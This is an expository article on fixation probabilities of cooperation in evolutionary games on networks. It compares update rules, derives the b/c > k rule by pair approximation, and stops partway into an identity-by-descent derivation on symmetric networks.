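# Identity by descent and pair approximation: deriving fixation probabilities of strategies on networks

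## Games on networks, update rules and the probability of taking over

Evolutionary game theory uses mathematics to study populations in which an individual's reproductive success depends on what the individuals around it do. The classical theory assumes that the population is infinite and that any two members are equally likely to meet. Natural selection then eliminates individuals who reduce their own reproductive success to help others. Real populations are finite, and their members interact mostly with neighbours. Evolutionary graph theory, which dates from 2005, therefore places individuals on a network. Each node holds one individual, and the links determine both who plays with whom and whose offspring can replace whom.

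When a single individual with a new strategy appears somewhere on a network, how likely are its descendants to end up on every node? Calculating this probability directly is infeasible for most networks. Pair approximation and identity by descent are two methods that avoid the direct calculation when the game only slightly affects reproduction. Both start from the same model.

### The game and its payoffs

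Take N individuals on a connected network that does not change over time. The number of neighbours of a node is its degree, k, and a network is regular if every node has the same degree. Each individual is either a cooperator (C) or a defector (D) and plays with all its neighbours. In the donation game a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

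| | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | b − c | −c |
| **D** | b | 0 |

The donation game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if b > c > 0. A defector earns c more than a cooperator against the same opponent, but two cooperators each earn more than two defectors. A general two-strategy game has payoffs R (C against C), S (C against D), T (D against C) and P (D against D). The donation game has R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0.

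An individual receives a payoff from each neighbour, and these are usually either summed or averaged. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) uses the sum, so a cooperator with i cooperators among its k neighbours earns bi − ck. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) uses the average, which gives bi/k − c. The choice only rescales all payoffs by a factor of k on a regular network, but it matters a good deal when degrees differ, as a later section explains. The payoffs below are averages.

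Payoff turns into fitness, meaning the rate of reproduction or the likelihood of being copied, by the rule

fitness = 1 + δ × payoff.

The 1 stands for everything else that affects reproduction, and δ is the strength of selection. Weak selection means that δ is so small that terms in δ² can be ignored, leaving only effects proportional to δ. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify this biologically by arguing that any one game is only one of many things that affect an individual's fitness.

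### One time step under four update rules

The model still needs a rule for who replaces whom. Four rules are common, and they lead to different outcomes for cooperation, so this section applies all four to the same example. Six individuals, numbered 1 to 6, sit in a ring. Individuals 1, 2 and 3 cooperate and the rest defect. Let b = 6, c = 1 and δ = 0.1, which is too large to count as weak selection but keeps the numbers easy to read. Individual 2 has two cooperating neighbours and earns 6 − 1 = 5. Individuals 1 and 3 have one cooperating neighbour each and earn 3 − 1 = 2. Defectors 4 and 6 also have one cooperating neighbour each and earn 3, and defector 5 has none and earns 0. The fitnesses of individuals 1 to 6 are therefore 1.2, 1.5, 1.2, 1.3, 1.0 and 1.3.

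Strategies can change only where a cooperator is next to a defector. The two such borders are mirror images, so we need to consider only the one between 3 and 4.

Under death-birth updating, an individual drawn uniformly at random dies, and one of its neighbours, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, reproduces into the empty node. If 4 dies (probability 1/6), cooperator 3 and defector 5 compete for the node, and the cooperator wins with probability 1.2/(1.2 + 1.0) = 0.545. If 3 dies, cooperator 2 and defector 4 compete, and the defector wins with probability 1.3/(1.5 + 1.3) = 0.464.

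Under birth-death updating, an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. The six fitnesses add up to 7.5. Cooperator 3 reproduces with probability 1.2/7.5, and its offspring replaces defector 4 half the time. Defector 4 reproduces with probability 1.3/7.5, and its offspring replaces cooperator 3 half the time.

Under **imitation** updating, a random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's with probability proportional to fitness, so its own fitness now counts too. Defector 4 becomes a cooperator with probability 1.2/(1.2 + 1.3 + 1.0) = 0.343, and cooperator 3 becomes a defector with probability 1.3/(1.5 + 1.2 + 1.3) = 0.325.

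**Pairwise comparison.** A random individual compares itself with a random neighbour and copies it with a probability that increases with x, the neighbour's fitness minus its own. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) lists 1/(1 + e^(−x)) as one form of this probability. With this form, defector 4 copies cooperator 3 with probability 0.475 if 4 is the one comparing, and cooperator 3 copies defector 4 with probability 0.525 if 3 is.

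Multiplying by the chance that the individual in question comes up at all gives the probabilities per time step:

| Rule | Cooperators gain node 4 | Defectors gain node 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 0.091 | 0.077 |
| Birth-death | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| Imitation | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.040 | 0.044 |

The update rules give different results because they make different individuals compete. Under birth-death and pairwise comparison, the two individuals at the border compete with each other. They have the same number of cooperating neighbours, but the defector does not incur the cost c, so it has the higher payoff. Under death-birth, individuals two steps apart compete for a vacancy. This brings in cooperator 2, which is inside the block and has the highest payoff of all. Imitation combines both kinds of competition.

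*Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* classes death-birth and birth-death as genetic processes and the other two as cultural ones, but the distinction is not strict. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) also interpret death-birth as social learning, in which an individual decides to drop its strategy and chooses among those of its neighbours. A population can also follow more than one rule. In *Mixed updating in structured populations*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026) let each time step be death-birth with some fixed probability and birth-death otherwise.

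### Fixation probability and the neutral baseline

Without further mutations, the population eventually becomes all C or all D and stays that way. The fixation probability of cooperation, ρC, is the probability of ending in all C after starting with one cooperator, on a node drawn uniformly at random, and N − 1 defectors. Likewise, ρD is the probability of ending in all D after starting with one defector, on a node drawn the same way, and N − 1 cooperators.

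Both numbers are compared with neutral drift, the same process with δ = 0. Everyone then has fitness 1, so strategy doesn't affect who reproduces or dies. Lineages still die out by chance until every living individual descends from one of the N founders. The founders' chances of being that ancestor add up to 1, so on any connected network a founder chosen uniformly at random has a chance of 1/N.

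A neutral mutant's chance of taking over can depend on where it starts. Maciejewski (2013) showed in *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations* that this chance is proportional to the degree of the starting node under death-birth updating and inversely proportional to it under birth-death updating. On a line of three nodes, a mutant in the middle takes over with probability 1/2 under death-birth and 1/5 under birth-death, while a mutant at either end has probabilities of 1/4 and 2/5. The average over the three nodes is 1/3 under both rules. On a regular network of N nodes, the chance is 1/N from every node.

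A proof in *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) shows what depends on the assumption of a uniform starting point. If mutations arise in newborns, they appear most often on the nodes whose occupants are replaced most often. On the three-node line with birth-death updating, that is the middle node, which is the worst one to start from, so the neutral fixation probability falls from 1/3 to 4/15. The conditions for cooperation in this and the following sections assume a uniform start unless stated otherwise.

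Selection can favour cooperation in two senses. The first, ρC > 1/N, means that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. The second, ρC > ρD, means that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. The two criteria are equivalent for the donation game under weak selection. A lone defector among cooperators saves the cost c and withholds the benefit b. This is the donation game with the signs of b and c reversed, plus a payoff of b − c that everybody gets. To first order in δ, the common payoff has no effect and reversing the signs reverses the effect of selection, so ρD is as far below 1/N as ρC is above it.

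Other games can satisfy one criterion and fail the other. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary games on cycles*, considered a ring on which individuals replace their neighbours but play with the whole population. For large N and weak selection, ρC exceeds 1/N if R + 2S > T + 2P, while ρC exceeds ρD if R + S > T + P.

### Why direct calculation fails

In principle, the fixation probability can be found by solving a system of linear equations. A state of the population records whether each of the N nodes cooperates (C) or defects (D), so there are 2^N states. For each state, the probability of ending in all C is the average of that probability over the possible next states, weighted by the chance of moving to each. The probabilities for all C (1) and all D (0) are already known, which leaves 2^N − 2 equations. The appendix to *Directionality of contact networks suppresses selection pressure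 in evolutionary dynamics* (2008) works through a network of three nodes, which needs six equations.

The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the network grows, because each added individual doubles the number of states. Hindersin, Möller and colleagues (2015) automated it for mutants of constant fitness in *Exact numerical calculation of fixation probability and time on graphs*; a game changes the entries of the matrix but not its size. Stored in full, the matrix takes 8.4 megabytes for 10 individuals and about 8,800 gigabytes for 20. Most entries are zero, and leaving them out reduces the second figure to 168 megabytes, which let them reach 23 individuals in a few minutes on a laptop. A network of 100 nodes has about 10^30 states. Even on a faster computer, the calculation would give only one number for one network and one choice of payoffs, without explaining the result, and no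 efficient algorithm for arbitrary selection strength exists unless P = NP.

The problem is smaller when many states are equivalent. For example, if every individual is a neighbour of every other, only the number of cooperators matters. On most networks their arrangement matters as well. If three cooperators stand in a row on a square lattice, the middle one dies and a defector from the row above takes its place, the two remaining cooperators have no cooperating neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues say this is why a direct calculation is impossible on regular networks in general, because the descendants of one mutant break up into many pieces, in a vast number of possible shapes.

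### The cycle, where the mutants stay together

On a cycle, a ring in which everyone has two neighbours, the descendants of a single mutant cooperator always form one unbroken block. An individual inside the block has cooperators on both sides, so if it is replaced, its replacement is also a cooperator. The block can therefore change only at its ends, by one node at a time, and the number of cooperators, i, describes the state completely up to rotation.

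Let λ(i) be the probability that i rises by one in a time step, μ(i) the probability that it falls by one, and g(i) = μ(i)/λ(i). A standard result for such one-dimensional processes, which Ohtsuki and Nowak apply to the cycle, is

ρC = 1 / [1 + g(1) + g(1)g(2) + … + g(1)g(2)···g(N−1)],

ρC/ρD = 1 / [g(1)g(2)···g(N−1)].

The second formula is the easier one to use. Take death-birth updating and a block of middling size. When the defector at the border dies, the rivals for its node are the border cooperator, with payoff b/2 − c, and a defector one step further out, with payoff 0. When the border cooperator dies, the rivals are the cooperator behind it, with b − c, and the border defector, with b/2. Each rival wins with probability close to 1/2, shifted by δ/4 times its payoff advantage, and the ratio λ(i)/μ(i) comes out as 1 + δ(b/2 − c). When the cooperators or the defectors are down to one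 or two, the payoffs near the border are different and the same reckoning has to be done again:

| Number of cooperators i | λ(i)/μ(i), to first order in δ |
|---|---|
| 1 or N − 1 | 1 − δc/2 |
| 2 or N − 2 | 1 + δ(b/4 − c) |
| 3 to N − 3 | 1 + δ(b/2 − c) |

For small δ, multiplying the ratios amounts to adding up the terms in δ. There are N − 5 states in the bottom row and two in each of the others, so

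ρC/ρD = 1 + δ[b(N − 4)/2 − c(N − 2)],

and selection favours cooperation if

b/c > 2(N − 2)/(N − 4).

Ohtsuki and Nowak write the same threshold as 2 + 4/(N − 4). It is 6 for a ring of five, 4 for the ring of six above, 2.25 for twenty individuals and 2.04 for a hundred, and it tends to 2 as the ring grows. With four individuals or fewer, no benefit is large enough. The excess over 2 comes entirely from states where one strategy has only one or two members left, so that no cooperator has two cooperating neighbours or no defector has two defecting neighbours.

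The same method works for the other update rules. For imitation the threshold is 4 + 18/(N − 6), so selection never favours cooperation on the ring of six, even though the table of time steps showed that cooperators have an advantage when they hold three of the six nodes. That advantage is not enough because the fixation probability depends on every state along the way. For birth-death updating the ratio ρC/ρD is 1 − δ[b + (N − 1)c], which is below 1 for every positive b and c. A larger benefit lowers the ratio further, because a lone cooperator gives that benefit to the neighbours it has to displace.

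These results are exact at weak selection, and the cycle also allows exact work at strong selection, as in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (2017). Allen and colleagues later found networks with thresholds below 2, which Ohtsuki and Nowak had taken to be the lowest that any network could offer. The cycle is still an especially useful test case, since any general method has to reproduce 2(N − 2)/(N − 4) when k = 2, or at least its limit for large N.

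### Forwards in pairs, backwards in ancestry

Weak selection makes other networks tractable. To first order, ρC equals 1/N plus δ times a correction that depends only on how the process behaves under neutral drift. In the donation game, payoffs add up neighbour by neighbour, so the correction depends only on how often two nodes a given distance apart are both cooperators, summed over the time before one strategy takes over, and not on the shapes of the scattered groups of cooperators.

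*The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) treats two established methods of finding fixation probabilities as the main analytical tools of the field. Pair approximation follows linked pairs forwards in time and assumes that a node's state depends on more distant nodes only through the neighbour in between. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues used it to derive their rule b/c > k for death-birth updating. The other method traces two individuals' ancestors backwards until the lines meet, and uses the meeting to work out whether the two are likely to share a strategy. Identity by descent and coalescence times both belong to this approach, which needs no assumption about distant nodes.

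## Pair approximation and the b/c > k rule

Pair approximation came to evolutionary games from ecology. Chen (2017), in *Wright-Fisher diffusions for evolutionary games with death-birth updating*, traces it to a 1992 model by Matsuda and colleagues, who put the Lotka–Volterra equations (the standard equations for competing species, or for predators and prey) on a lattice. In such models, how fast a species spreads depends on how often its members sit next to members of another species, so the equation for single nodes contains the frequencies of pairs. The equation for pairs contains the frequencies of triplets, and so on, so the system of equations never closes. Pair approximation closes it by estimating the frequencies of all larger groups from those of pairs.

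Van Baalen and Rand applied pair approximation to altruism in *The Unit of Selection in Viscous Populations and the Evolution of Altruism* (1998). Biologists had long disputed whether altruism can evolve when offspring stay close to their parents, because limited dispersal shields altruists from non-altruists but also keeps altruism from spreading. In this model, each node is empty or holds a cooperator or a defector, and individuals reproduce, die and migrate. Ohtsuki and colleagues worked out that, without migration, a few cooperators can invade a population of defectors if b/c > k²/(k − 1), which is 4.5 for k = 3 and about 5.3 for k = 4. This condition concerns only whether rare cooperators become more common, while a fixation probability also depends on what happens afterwards, until the last defector dies.

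Ohtsuki and colleagues wanted to find the fixation probability. They left no node empty, so exactly one birth follows each death and N stays fixed. The derivation below is theirs, for death-birth updating and the donation game. It adds up an individual's payoffs over its k neighbours instead of averaging them, but the threshold for b/c on a regular network is the same either way.

### Two numbers in place of 2^N states

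Let p_C be the fraction of cooperators in the population, and let q_C|C be the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. All other facts about single nodes and pairs follow from these two numbers. A cooperator's neighbour defects with probability q_D|C = 1 − q_C|C. A link between a cooperator and a defector looks the same from either end, so p_C × q_D|C equals p_D × q_C|D, and therefore

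q_C|D = p_C(1 − q_C|C)/(1 − p_C).

The shared value, p_CD = p_C × q_D|C, is the probability that a random individual cooperates and a random neighbour of that individual defects.

The equations for p_C and q_C|C also involve nodes two steps apart, which pair approximation handles with a closure assumption. If a node's neighbour is a cooperator, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, assume that the node cooperates with probability q_C|C even when we also know the strategy of another neighbour of that cooperator. In general notation, q_i|jl = q_i|j.

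Pair approximation is most accurate on networks without loops. On a Bethe lattice, an infinite tree in which every node has k neighbours, the only path between two nodes two steps apart runs through the node between them. In a triangle, those two nodes are also neighbours, so they can replace each other directly. Ohtsuki and colleagues describe the results of pair approximation as exact on Bethe lattices. That is correct for the donation game, although the closure itself is not quite exact even there. Finite trees are unsuitable for simulations because most of their nodes lie at the edge and have only one neighbour. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore simulated random regular networks, in which links are random except that every node has k of them, and short loops become rare as N grows. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* also found the method more reliable on networks without loops.

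### What one death does

A random individual dies. Suppose that it is a defector, which happens with probability 1 − p_C. Each of its neighbours has k − 1 other neighbours, and the dying defector gave it nothing. The expected payoffs of the neighbours that compete for the empty node are

- cooperator: b(k − 1)q_C|C − kc,
- defector: b(k − 1)q_C|D.

If the dead individual was a cooperator, every neighbour has also received b from it, so both payoffs are higher by b. The cooperator's lead over the defector is the same in the two cases:

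G = b(k − 1)(q_C|C − q_C|D) − kc.

Now let the empty node have k_C cooperating and k_D defecting neighbours. To first order in δ, a cooperator takes it with probability

k_C/k + δG × k_C k_D/k².

The first term is the fraction of neighbours who are cooperators. The second is the effect of selection, which is zero if all the neighbours have the same strategy.

Averaging over possible neighbourhoods requires the closure again, since it lets us treat the k neighbours as independent draws. Without selection, cooperators gain a node with probability p_D × q_C|D and lose one with probability p_C × q_D|C. Both products equal p_CD, so they cancel. What remains is the effect of selection on the expected change in p_C per time step:

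E[Δp_C] = (δ/N) × ((k − 1)/k) × p_CD × (q_C|C + q_D|D) × G.

The global frequency of cooperators therefore has a systematic tendency to move only in proportion to δ.

### The neighbourhoods settle first

Pairs behave differently, because birth and death rearrange them even when δ = 0. When a cooperator's offspring takes a node from a defector, the new cooperator has at least one cooperating neighbour, namely its parent. The other k − 1 neighbours cooperate with probability q_C|D each, since they used to surround a defector. The number of links between cooperators rises by 1 + (k − 1)q_C|D on average. When a defector's offspring takes a node from a cooperator, one neighbour of the dead cooperator must be the defecting parent, and the number of such links falls by (k − 1)q_C|C on average. Under neutral drift the two events are equally likely. The links between cooperators are therefore in balance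 when

(k − 1)q_C|C = (k − 1)q_C|D + 1.

The pairs reach this balance after about N time steps, by which time most individuals have been replaced once or twice. Chance alone takes on the order of N² steps to change p_C substantially, and selection takes on the order of N/δ. So if N is large and δ is small, p_C is practically constant while q_C|C adjusts to it, and from then on q_C|C follows p_C. The game plays no part in the adjustment. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* describes how neutral drift creates clusters of like individuals, which affect the fate of cooperation without being affected by it.

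Inserting the expression for q_C|D into the balance gives

q_C|C = p_C + (1 − p_C)/(k − 1).

A cooperator's neighbour thus behaves like a certain cooperator with probability 1/(k − 1) and like a random member of the population otherwise.

If k = 3 and one individual in ten cooperates, so that p_C = 0.1, then q_C|C = 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55 and q_C|D = 0.1 × 0.45/0.9 = 0.05. A cooperator and a defector competing for an empty node each have two other neighbours. On average, 1.1 of the cooperator's two cooperate, compared with 0.1 of the defector's. With b = 4 and c = 1, the cooperator's payoff is 4 × 1.1 − 3 = 1.4 and the defector's is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, a difference of 1. If half the population cooperates, the average numbers of cooperating neighbours are 1.5 and 0.5, and the payoffs are 3 and 2, so the difference is still 1.

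It stays the same at every frequency, because the balance condition always gives the cooperator exactly one more cooperating neighbour than its rival. That neighbour is worth b, and being a cooperator costs c for each of k neighbours. Hence

G = b − kc.

The rule is already visible in this line, but a positive lead at one moment is not yet a fixation probability.

### From the payoff lead to the fixation probability

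With q_C|C tied to p_C, only one variable is left. The balance also gives q_C|C + q_D|D = k/(k − 1), which cancels the factor (k − 1)/k in the expected change, and p_CD = p_C(1 − p_C)(k − 2)/(k − 1). Per time step, the mean and variance of the change in p_C are

mean = (δ/N) × ((k − 2)/(k − 1)) × p_C(1 − p_C) × (b − kc),

variance = (2/N²) × ((k − 2)/(k − 1)) × p_C(1 − p_C).

For large N, p_C moves in such small steps that we can treat it as a continuous quantity pushed about by chance, a diffusion. Let φ(y) be the probability that cooperators take over when their frequency is y. This probability must equal its own average one step later, which for small steps means

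mean × φ′(y) + ½ × variance × φ″(y) = 0.

The factors that contain y and (k − 2)/(k − 1) appear in both terms and drop out. The network slows selection and chance by the same proportion, so this slowing has no effect on who wins. The equation reduces to φ″ = −Sφ′ with S = δN(b − kc). Since φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1, its solution is

φ(y) = (1 − e^(−Sy))/(1 − e^(−S)),

which for small S is approximately y + (S/2)y(1 − y). A single cooperator has y = 1/N, and so

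ρC ≈ 1/N + δ(N − 1)(b − kc)/(2N).

The fixation probability exceeds the neutral 1/N if and only if **b/c > k**. With N = 100, k = 3, b = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, the fixation probability is about 0.0105, compared with the neutral 0.01. If b falls to 2, the bracket becomes −1 and the probability drops to about 0.0095. As before, ρD lies equally far on the other side of 1/N.

For k = 2, both the mean and the variance are zero, so the derivation fails. The exact calculation for the cycle covers this case, and its threshold tends to 2 as the cycle grows. For k of 3 or more, the rule assumes that N is much larger than k. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that it agreed well with their simulations.

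Ohtsuki and colleagues attribute the difference between van Baalen and Rand's threshold, k²/(k − 1), and their own, k, to the difference between invasion and fixation. But in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, b − kc has the same sign whether cooperators are rare or common, so a test of invasion would also give k once the neighbourhoods have settled. Other differences between the models must therefore contribute to the larger threshold, the most obvious being the empty nodes in van Baalen and Rand's model.

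Ohtsuki and colleagues also compare their rule with Hamilton's rule, under which kin selection favours altruism if b/c > 1/r, where r is the genetic relatedness of donor and recipient. In this comparison 1/k plays the role of relatedness, since individuals' fates are more closely linked when they have fewer neighbours.

### Why birth-death fails and imitation needs k + 2

The balance of pairs is the same for all four update rules because it comes from neutral drift. As on the ring of six, the rules differ in which individuals compete.

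Under birth-death updating, the rivals are a cooperator and a defector who share a link. The cooperator has on average (k − 1)q_C|C cooperating neighbours. The defector has (k − 1)q_C|D among its other neighbours, plus the cooperator itself, which makes exactly the same number. As on the ring, only the cost separates them, and the cooperator's payoff is lower by kc. The same diffusion calculation yields

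ρC ≈ 1/N − δ(N − 1)kc/(2N),

which is below 1/N for any positive cost. The benefit has dropped out entirely, and no value of b can rescue cooperation. On a finite ring the exact formula does contain b, but only as a small extra disadvantage that does not grow with N.

Ohtsuki and Nowak show in an appendix that pairwise comparison gives the same equation as birth-death updating, apart from the speed.

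Imitation mixes the two kinds of contest. An individual that reconsiders its strategy compares its neighbours with one another, and there cooperators lead by b − kc, as under death-birth. It also compares them with itself. That is a contest between linked individuals, in which cooperators trail by kc. When we average over all neighbourhoods, the comparisons among neighbours have weight k and the comparisons with the individual itself have weight 2:

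k(b − kc) − 2kc = k[b − (k + 2)c].

Selection therefore favours cooperation if b/c > k + 2. A defector at the edge of a cluster usually earns more than a cooperator there, so it is less likely to give up its strategy, and cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio to make up for this. For k = 2 the condition is b/c > 4, which matches the exact result in the limit of a long ring.

Ohtsuki and colleagues explain the 2 in another way. Imitation is death-birth updating on a network in which every node also has a link to itself. Both ends of that link are at the same node, so it adds 2 to the number of link ends there. The condition that b/c must exceed the number of link ends at a node then covers both update rules.

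| Update rule | Who competes | Cooperator's payoff lead | Selection favours cooperation if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | Two neighbours of an empty node | b − kc | b/c > k |
| Imitation | Neighbours with one another (weight k) and with the individual itself (weight 2) | b − kc and −kc | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death | Two linked individuals | −kc | Never |
| Pairwise comparison | Two linked individuals | −kc | Never |

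### The replicator equation on graphs

In an infinitely large population, chance averages out and only the systematic change in frequencies remains. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the replicator equation describes this change: a strategy's frequency x grows at the rate x × (the strategy's average payoff − the population's average payoff). In the donation game, the frequency of cooperators changes at the rate −c × x(1 − x), so they always disappear.

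Ohtsuki and Nowak repeated the pair calculation for any number of strategies on a regular network with k of 3 or more. They arrived at the replicator equation again, with altered payoffs. For a game with two strategies and payoffs R, S, T and P, the alteration is a single number H, which moves from one strategy's account to the other's:

| | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | R | S + H |
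| **D** | T − H | P |

The value of H depends on the update rule:

- birth-death and pairwise comparison: H = (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2),
- death-birth: H = [(k + 1)R + S − T − (k + 1)P]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)],
- imitation: H = [(k + 3)R + 3S − 3T − (k + 3)P]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)].

H measures how well a strategy does in local competition. R and P enter because like individuals cluster and so meet their own kind more often than by chance. S and T enter because what a player gives to a direct competitor counts against the player. Ohtsuki and Nowak call these effects assortativeness and spite. The two have equal weight under birth-death updating, but under death-birth updating assortativeness has k + 1 times the weight of spite. As k grows, H shrinks to zero and the equation returns to its ordinary form.

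In the donation game with k = 3, b = 4, c = 1 and death-birth updating, H is 7/4. A cooperator's altered payoffs are 3 against a cooperator and 0.75 against a defector, and a defector's are 2.25 and 0, so cooperation is now better by 0.75 against either opponent. In general, the cooperators' frequency changes at a rate proportional to b − kc under death-birth updating, b − (k + 2)c under imitation and −c under birth-death. The signs of these expressions also determine whether selection favours the fixation of cooperation.

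The equation can also produce outcomes that never occur in the donation game. Ohtsuki and Nowak consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1. Defectors win in a well-mixed population, but on a network with k = 3 and death-birth updating, H is 2 and the altered payoffs produce a stable mixture of half cooperators and half defectors. With R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8 on the same network, H is 3, and cooperators win only if they start above a frequency of 5/7.

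Ohtsuki and Nowak also apply the equation to the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are trapped on either side of a snowdrift. Each gains b if somebody clears it, and those who shovel share the cost c. Under death-birth and imitation updating, the network always supports more cooperators than a well-mixed population. Under birth-death updating, H is (b − 3c/2)/(k − 2), so the network helps cooperators only if b/c > 3/2 and harms them otherwise. They note that this agrees qualitatively with earlier simulations by Hauert and Doebeli, in which spatial structure often reduced cooperation.

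### What mathematicians have proved

This derivation is not a proof. Chen identified two hypotheses behind the closed equations: the neighbours of a dying individual are independent draws, and each competitor's own neighbourhood can stand in for the average neighbourhood of its strategy. Chen did not see how to verify either and took a different route to the same result. At small δ the game only slightly disturbs neutral drift, and mathematicians already knew that under neutral drift the frequency of a type on a large network follows a diffusion. Chen used this to prove that in the donation game on large random regular networks, with δ of the order of 1/N, the frequency of cooperators also follows a diffusion, with a systematic part proportional to b − kc. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) had already established the death-birth and imitation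 conditions by studying when random walks on the network meet.

The b/c > k rule can be right even though the closure is not quite exact. In a row of three nodes in an infinite tree, the middle individual may have arrived recently, while its two neighbours may both descend from an earlier occupant of the middle node. Knowing the middle individual's strategy then does not make the neighbours' strategies independent. This does not affect the rule in the donation game, because the first-order effect of selection depends only on pairs of individuals, here up to three steps apart, and the closure treats pairs correctly. Under neutral drift on the tree, the correlation between the strategies of two individuals d steps apart is 1/(k − 1)^d, and the closure gives the same value at every distance. In most other games groups of three matter too, so the closure is only an approximation on any network.

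Ohtsuki and Nowak conjectured that their equation would also describe many networks with unequal degrees, with the average degree in place of k. Chen (2020), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, confirmed part of this conjecture for death-birth updating. When δ is small but much larger than 1/N, so that selection outweighs chance, the frequencies follow a replicator equation on a wide range of large networks, which need not resemble trees. But the constants in the equation come from the times at which lines of descent meet, and Chen could not show that the average degree determines them. The theorem also does not recover Ohtsuki and Nowak's explicit formulas for general payoffs on random regular networks.

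### Groups at the nodes

In *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs*, Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023) object to the model's update rules, which tie each birth to a death on a neighbouring node, because real microbes do not follow such rules. They instead placed a well-mixed group on every node, where the original model has a single individual. Individuals play the donation game within their own group, and they divide, die and migrate to neighbouring nodes at separate rates. Migration is so rare that a migrant's descendants have either taken over the new group or died out before another migrant arrives. Each group therefore consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors almost all the time, so the nodes can again be labelled C or D.

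Moawad and colleagues then went through the 2006 derivation line by line. Let there be M groups of n individuals. A defecting group turns cooperative if a migrant arrives from a cooperating neighbour and the migrant's descendants take over. The chance that the migrant is a cooperator is k_C/k, as before. Its chance of taking over depends only on the game inside the group, where it is a lone cooperator among defectors:

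(1/n) × {1 − (δ/2)[b + c(n − 1)]}.

This is below the neutral 1/n. A lone defector that arrives in a cooperating group has the same chance with a plus sign. The pairs reach the same balance as in the original model, with q_C|C = p_C + (1 − p_C)/(k − 1), so cooperating groups cluster just as cooperating individuals did. But the clustering no longer helps, because a cooperating group gives nothing to its neighbours. Starting from one cooperating group, the probability that cooperators take over all M is

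(1/M) × {1 − (δ/2)(M − 1)[b + c(n − 1)]}.

The degree k does not appear in the expression, and the fixation probability is below 1/M for every positive b and c. A larger benefit lowers the probability further, as it does for birth-death updating on a ring.

The support for this result comes mainly from the derivation. Moawad and colleagues also simulated a ring of five groups and a lattice of nine, with b = 2 and c = 1, and found no advantage for cooperators. But at that ratio, death-birth updating with one individual per node would not favour cooperation on either network, so the simulations could not distinguish the two models. They do suggest that the result holds under more frequent migration, which the derivation leaves out.

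The rule b/c > k thus depends on the life cycle as well as the network. The same links must carry the benefits and the competition for space, and an individual's payoff must affect its chance of filling a nearby place. In the model with groups, the benefits stay inside the nodes and only migrants travel along the links. Group size does not explain the difference, which Moawad and colleagues attribute to the separation of scales, with cooperation inside the groups and spatial structure between them.

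Their conclusion also depends on an assumption, which they acknowledge, that a group of cooperators sends out no more migrants than a group of defectors. Biologists call this soft selection. If cooperating groups grow larger or send out more offspring, cooperators can become more common overall even while their share falls within every group. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) studies a network of groups with this kind of feedback. In its death-birth version, a poorly performing group disappears and a fragment of its best-performing neighbour takes its place. Cooperation persists for a range of selection strengths within the groups, but its average level is somewhat lower than in the birth-death version, the reverse of the ranking with one individual per node.

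## Identity by descent on symmetric networks

Pair approximation gives the threshold b/c > k only for networks much larger than k. Tracing ancestry backwards gives the exact weak-selection threshold at any size if the network is symmetric, meaning that it looks the same from every node. Rings are symmetric, and so are all lattices whose edges wrap around, as *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (2023) points out. Every symmetric network is regular, but the thresholds for death-birth and imitation updating hold on all regular networks, as *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* proves by other means. Allen and colleagues later found a formula for any network, but the argument for symmetric networks is short enough to give in full.

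### Common ancestors under neutral drift

Two individuals are identical by descent (IBD) if no mutation separates either of them from their common ancestor. The geneticist Gustave Malécot used the idea in the late 1940s to work out how genetic similarity falls with distance. IBD individuals always have the same strategy, so the probability that two individuals are IBD measures how strongly strategies cluster.

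The model so far has no mutation, so everybody eventually descends from one founder and is IBD to everybody else. Allen and Nowak therefore let each newborn mutate with a small probability u. A mutant becomes a cooperator or a defector with equal probability and is IBD only to itself. Other newborns copy their parent.

Let q_ij be the probability that the individuals on nodes i and j are IBD under neutral drift, once the process has run for a long time. If i and j are the same node, q_ij is 1. If they are different, consider whichever of the two individuals was born later. It is equally likely to be the one on i or the one on j. Its parent lived on a random neighbouring node, and it is IBD to the older individual only if it did not mutate and its parent was IBD to that individual. Hence

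q_ij = (1 − u) × ½ × [average of q_hj over the neighbours h of i + average of q_ih over the neighbours h of j].

This gives one linear equation for each pair of nodes, so a network of 100 nodes has 4,950 equations instead of 2^100. On a symmetric network we do not need to solve these equations, because the thresholds depend only on averages over random walks. A random walk starts at a node and moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. Let q(n) be the average IBD probability between the two ends of an n-step walk, and let p(n) be the probability that the walk ends where it started. We have p(0) = 1, p(1) = 0 and p(2) = 1/k, because a two-step walk returns to its start only if the second step reverses the first.

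Averaging the recursion over all n-step walks gives

q(n) = p(n) + (1 − u) × [q(n+1) − p(n) q(1)].

The first term covers walks that have returned to their start, since every individual is IBD to itself. Otherwise, the walk ends at another individual, and the path from the older individual to the younger one's parent is one step longer. The subtracted part removes the walks that the first term already covers.

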